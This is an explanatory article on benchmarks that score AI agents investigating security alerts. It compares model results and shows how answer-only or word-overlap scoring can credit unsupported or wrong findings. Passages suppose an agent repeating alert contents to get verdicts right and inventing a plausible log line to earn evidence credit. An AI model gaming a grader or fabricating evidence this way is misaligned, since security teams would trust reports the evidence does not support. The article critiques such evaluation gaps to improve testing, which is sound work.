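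Three runs on one case are also too few to rank the models with much confidence. Kimi K3's best run matched as many items exactly as Claude's best. A security team that ran Kimi once could have recorded 35% or 50%, and might have drawn different conclusions. The answer key is public, so the models may have seen it in training, and newer models may do better. As with the accuracy run for *witness*, the developer ran these tests, but has published every report, log and scorecard for others to check.

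### What benchmarks of final answers leave out

SIABench, a benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, is a careful test of whether an agent's answers are correct, but it doesn't measure whether the evidence supports them. Its main part has 25 practice incidents with 229 questions. The agent receives one question at a time, runs forensic tools in a virtual machine, summarises their output and answers or gives up. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares the answer with the correct one.

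Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 81.7% of questions correct per incident. GPT-5 averaged 80.7%. But Claude answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in only 5. This is partly because the questions build on each other, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from network traffic can't answer later questions about that file. For a team that wants complete reports, the number of incidents with every answer correct is therefore more useful than the average score.

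A benchmark that records only whether an answer is right does not detect a poor justification for a correct answer. In one example from such a benchmark, GPT-4o mini had to identify the machine that was scanning another for open ports. It named the right address, but its main reason was that this machine had made 6,365 connections, mostly to port 80. A port scan tries many different ports, so thousands of connections to one port are weak evidence of a scan. The same output listed other ports, which would have been better evidence.

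The questions also give the agent help that it wouldn't have in a real investigation. Jajodia and colleagues reworded them to remove assumptions, so that "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" became a question about whether there was any scan. The agent still learns from the new question that it should look for one. The researchers accept this limit because they wanted to test a junior analyst's skills. All 25 incidents are real attacks, so this part can't show how often an agent would report an attack on a clean system.

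A second part of SIABench does include harmless activity, with 55 alerts from attacks and 80 false alarms. Here are the combined results from its two datasets:

| Model | Attacks missed, of 55 | False alarms accepted, of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 98% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 34 | 69% |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy, but Claude missed fewer attacks, which may matter more to a SOC. The difference of two alerts is too small to show that Claude is better at catching attacks. These models are about a year old or older, so the results are more useful for choosing a measure than a model.

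#### Benchmarks that score the investigation

Blackard (2026), in *From Alert to Evidence*, notes that many AI tools can summarise an alert but that an investigation usually requires more than a static summary. A benchmark that scores only the verdict doesn't measure whether an agent investigated the alert, because the agent could learn that a certain alert is usually real, repeat its contents and get the verdict right.

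In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this at Amazon Web Services by replaying attacks in test cloud accounts and having security engineers list what a thorough investigation should find. A finding counts as novel if the alert doesn't already contain it, the agent had to query a tool to get it, and it is independent evidence for or against an attack.

Amazon's agent correctly identified 97.1% of 475 attacks and dismissed 73.4% of 319 harmless cases. On the attacks, it covered only 41.9% of the novel findings, and even that figure may be too high, because the paper's breakdown by attack type averages about 34%. A buyer who saw only the 97.1% would not know that the agent missed more than half of the novel findings.

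The scoring method agreed with human judgements 91.3% of the time, but it can give full credit to a finding with the wrong address. The software measures how many words the reported and expected findings share in the same order, and accepts a score above 0.42 as a match. If the expected finding is "svc-backup logged on to FS-07 from 10.4.8.22" and the agent reports 10.4.8.32, six of seven words match and the score is about 0.86, so the software accepts the finding.

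Other benchmarks use a model to look for evidence in the report. *LEGION* (2026) gives no credit for repeating the alert or speculating, and requires specifics such as addresses, times or tool output. *SecRespond* (2026) awards separate points for discovering something, citing specific evidence for it and attributing it. These rules are better than scoring the verdict alone, but both judging models work from the report and a list of expected findings, so an agent could earn the evidence point by inventing a plausible log line.

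To catch correct answers that the evidence doesn't support, a benchmark has to examine what the agent did. One Elastic benchmark examines the tools an agent called and every parameter it passed, then judges the results blind. A team without such software can take 50 correct answers from any benchmark it runs, open the saved tool calls and count how many of the answers the evidence supports.
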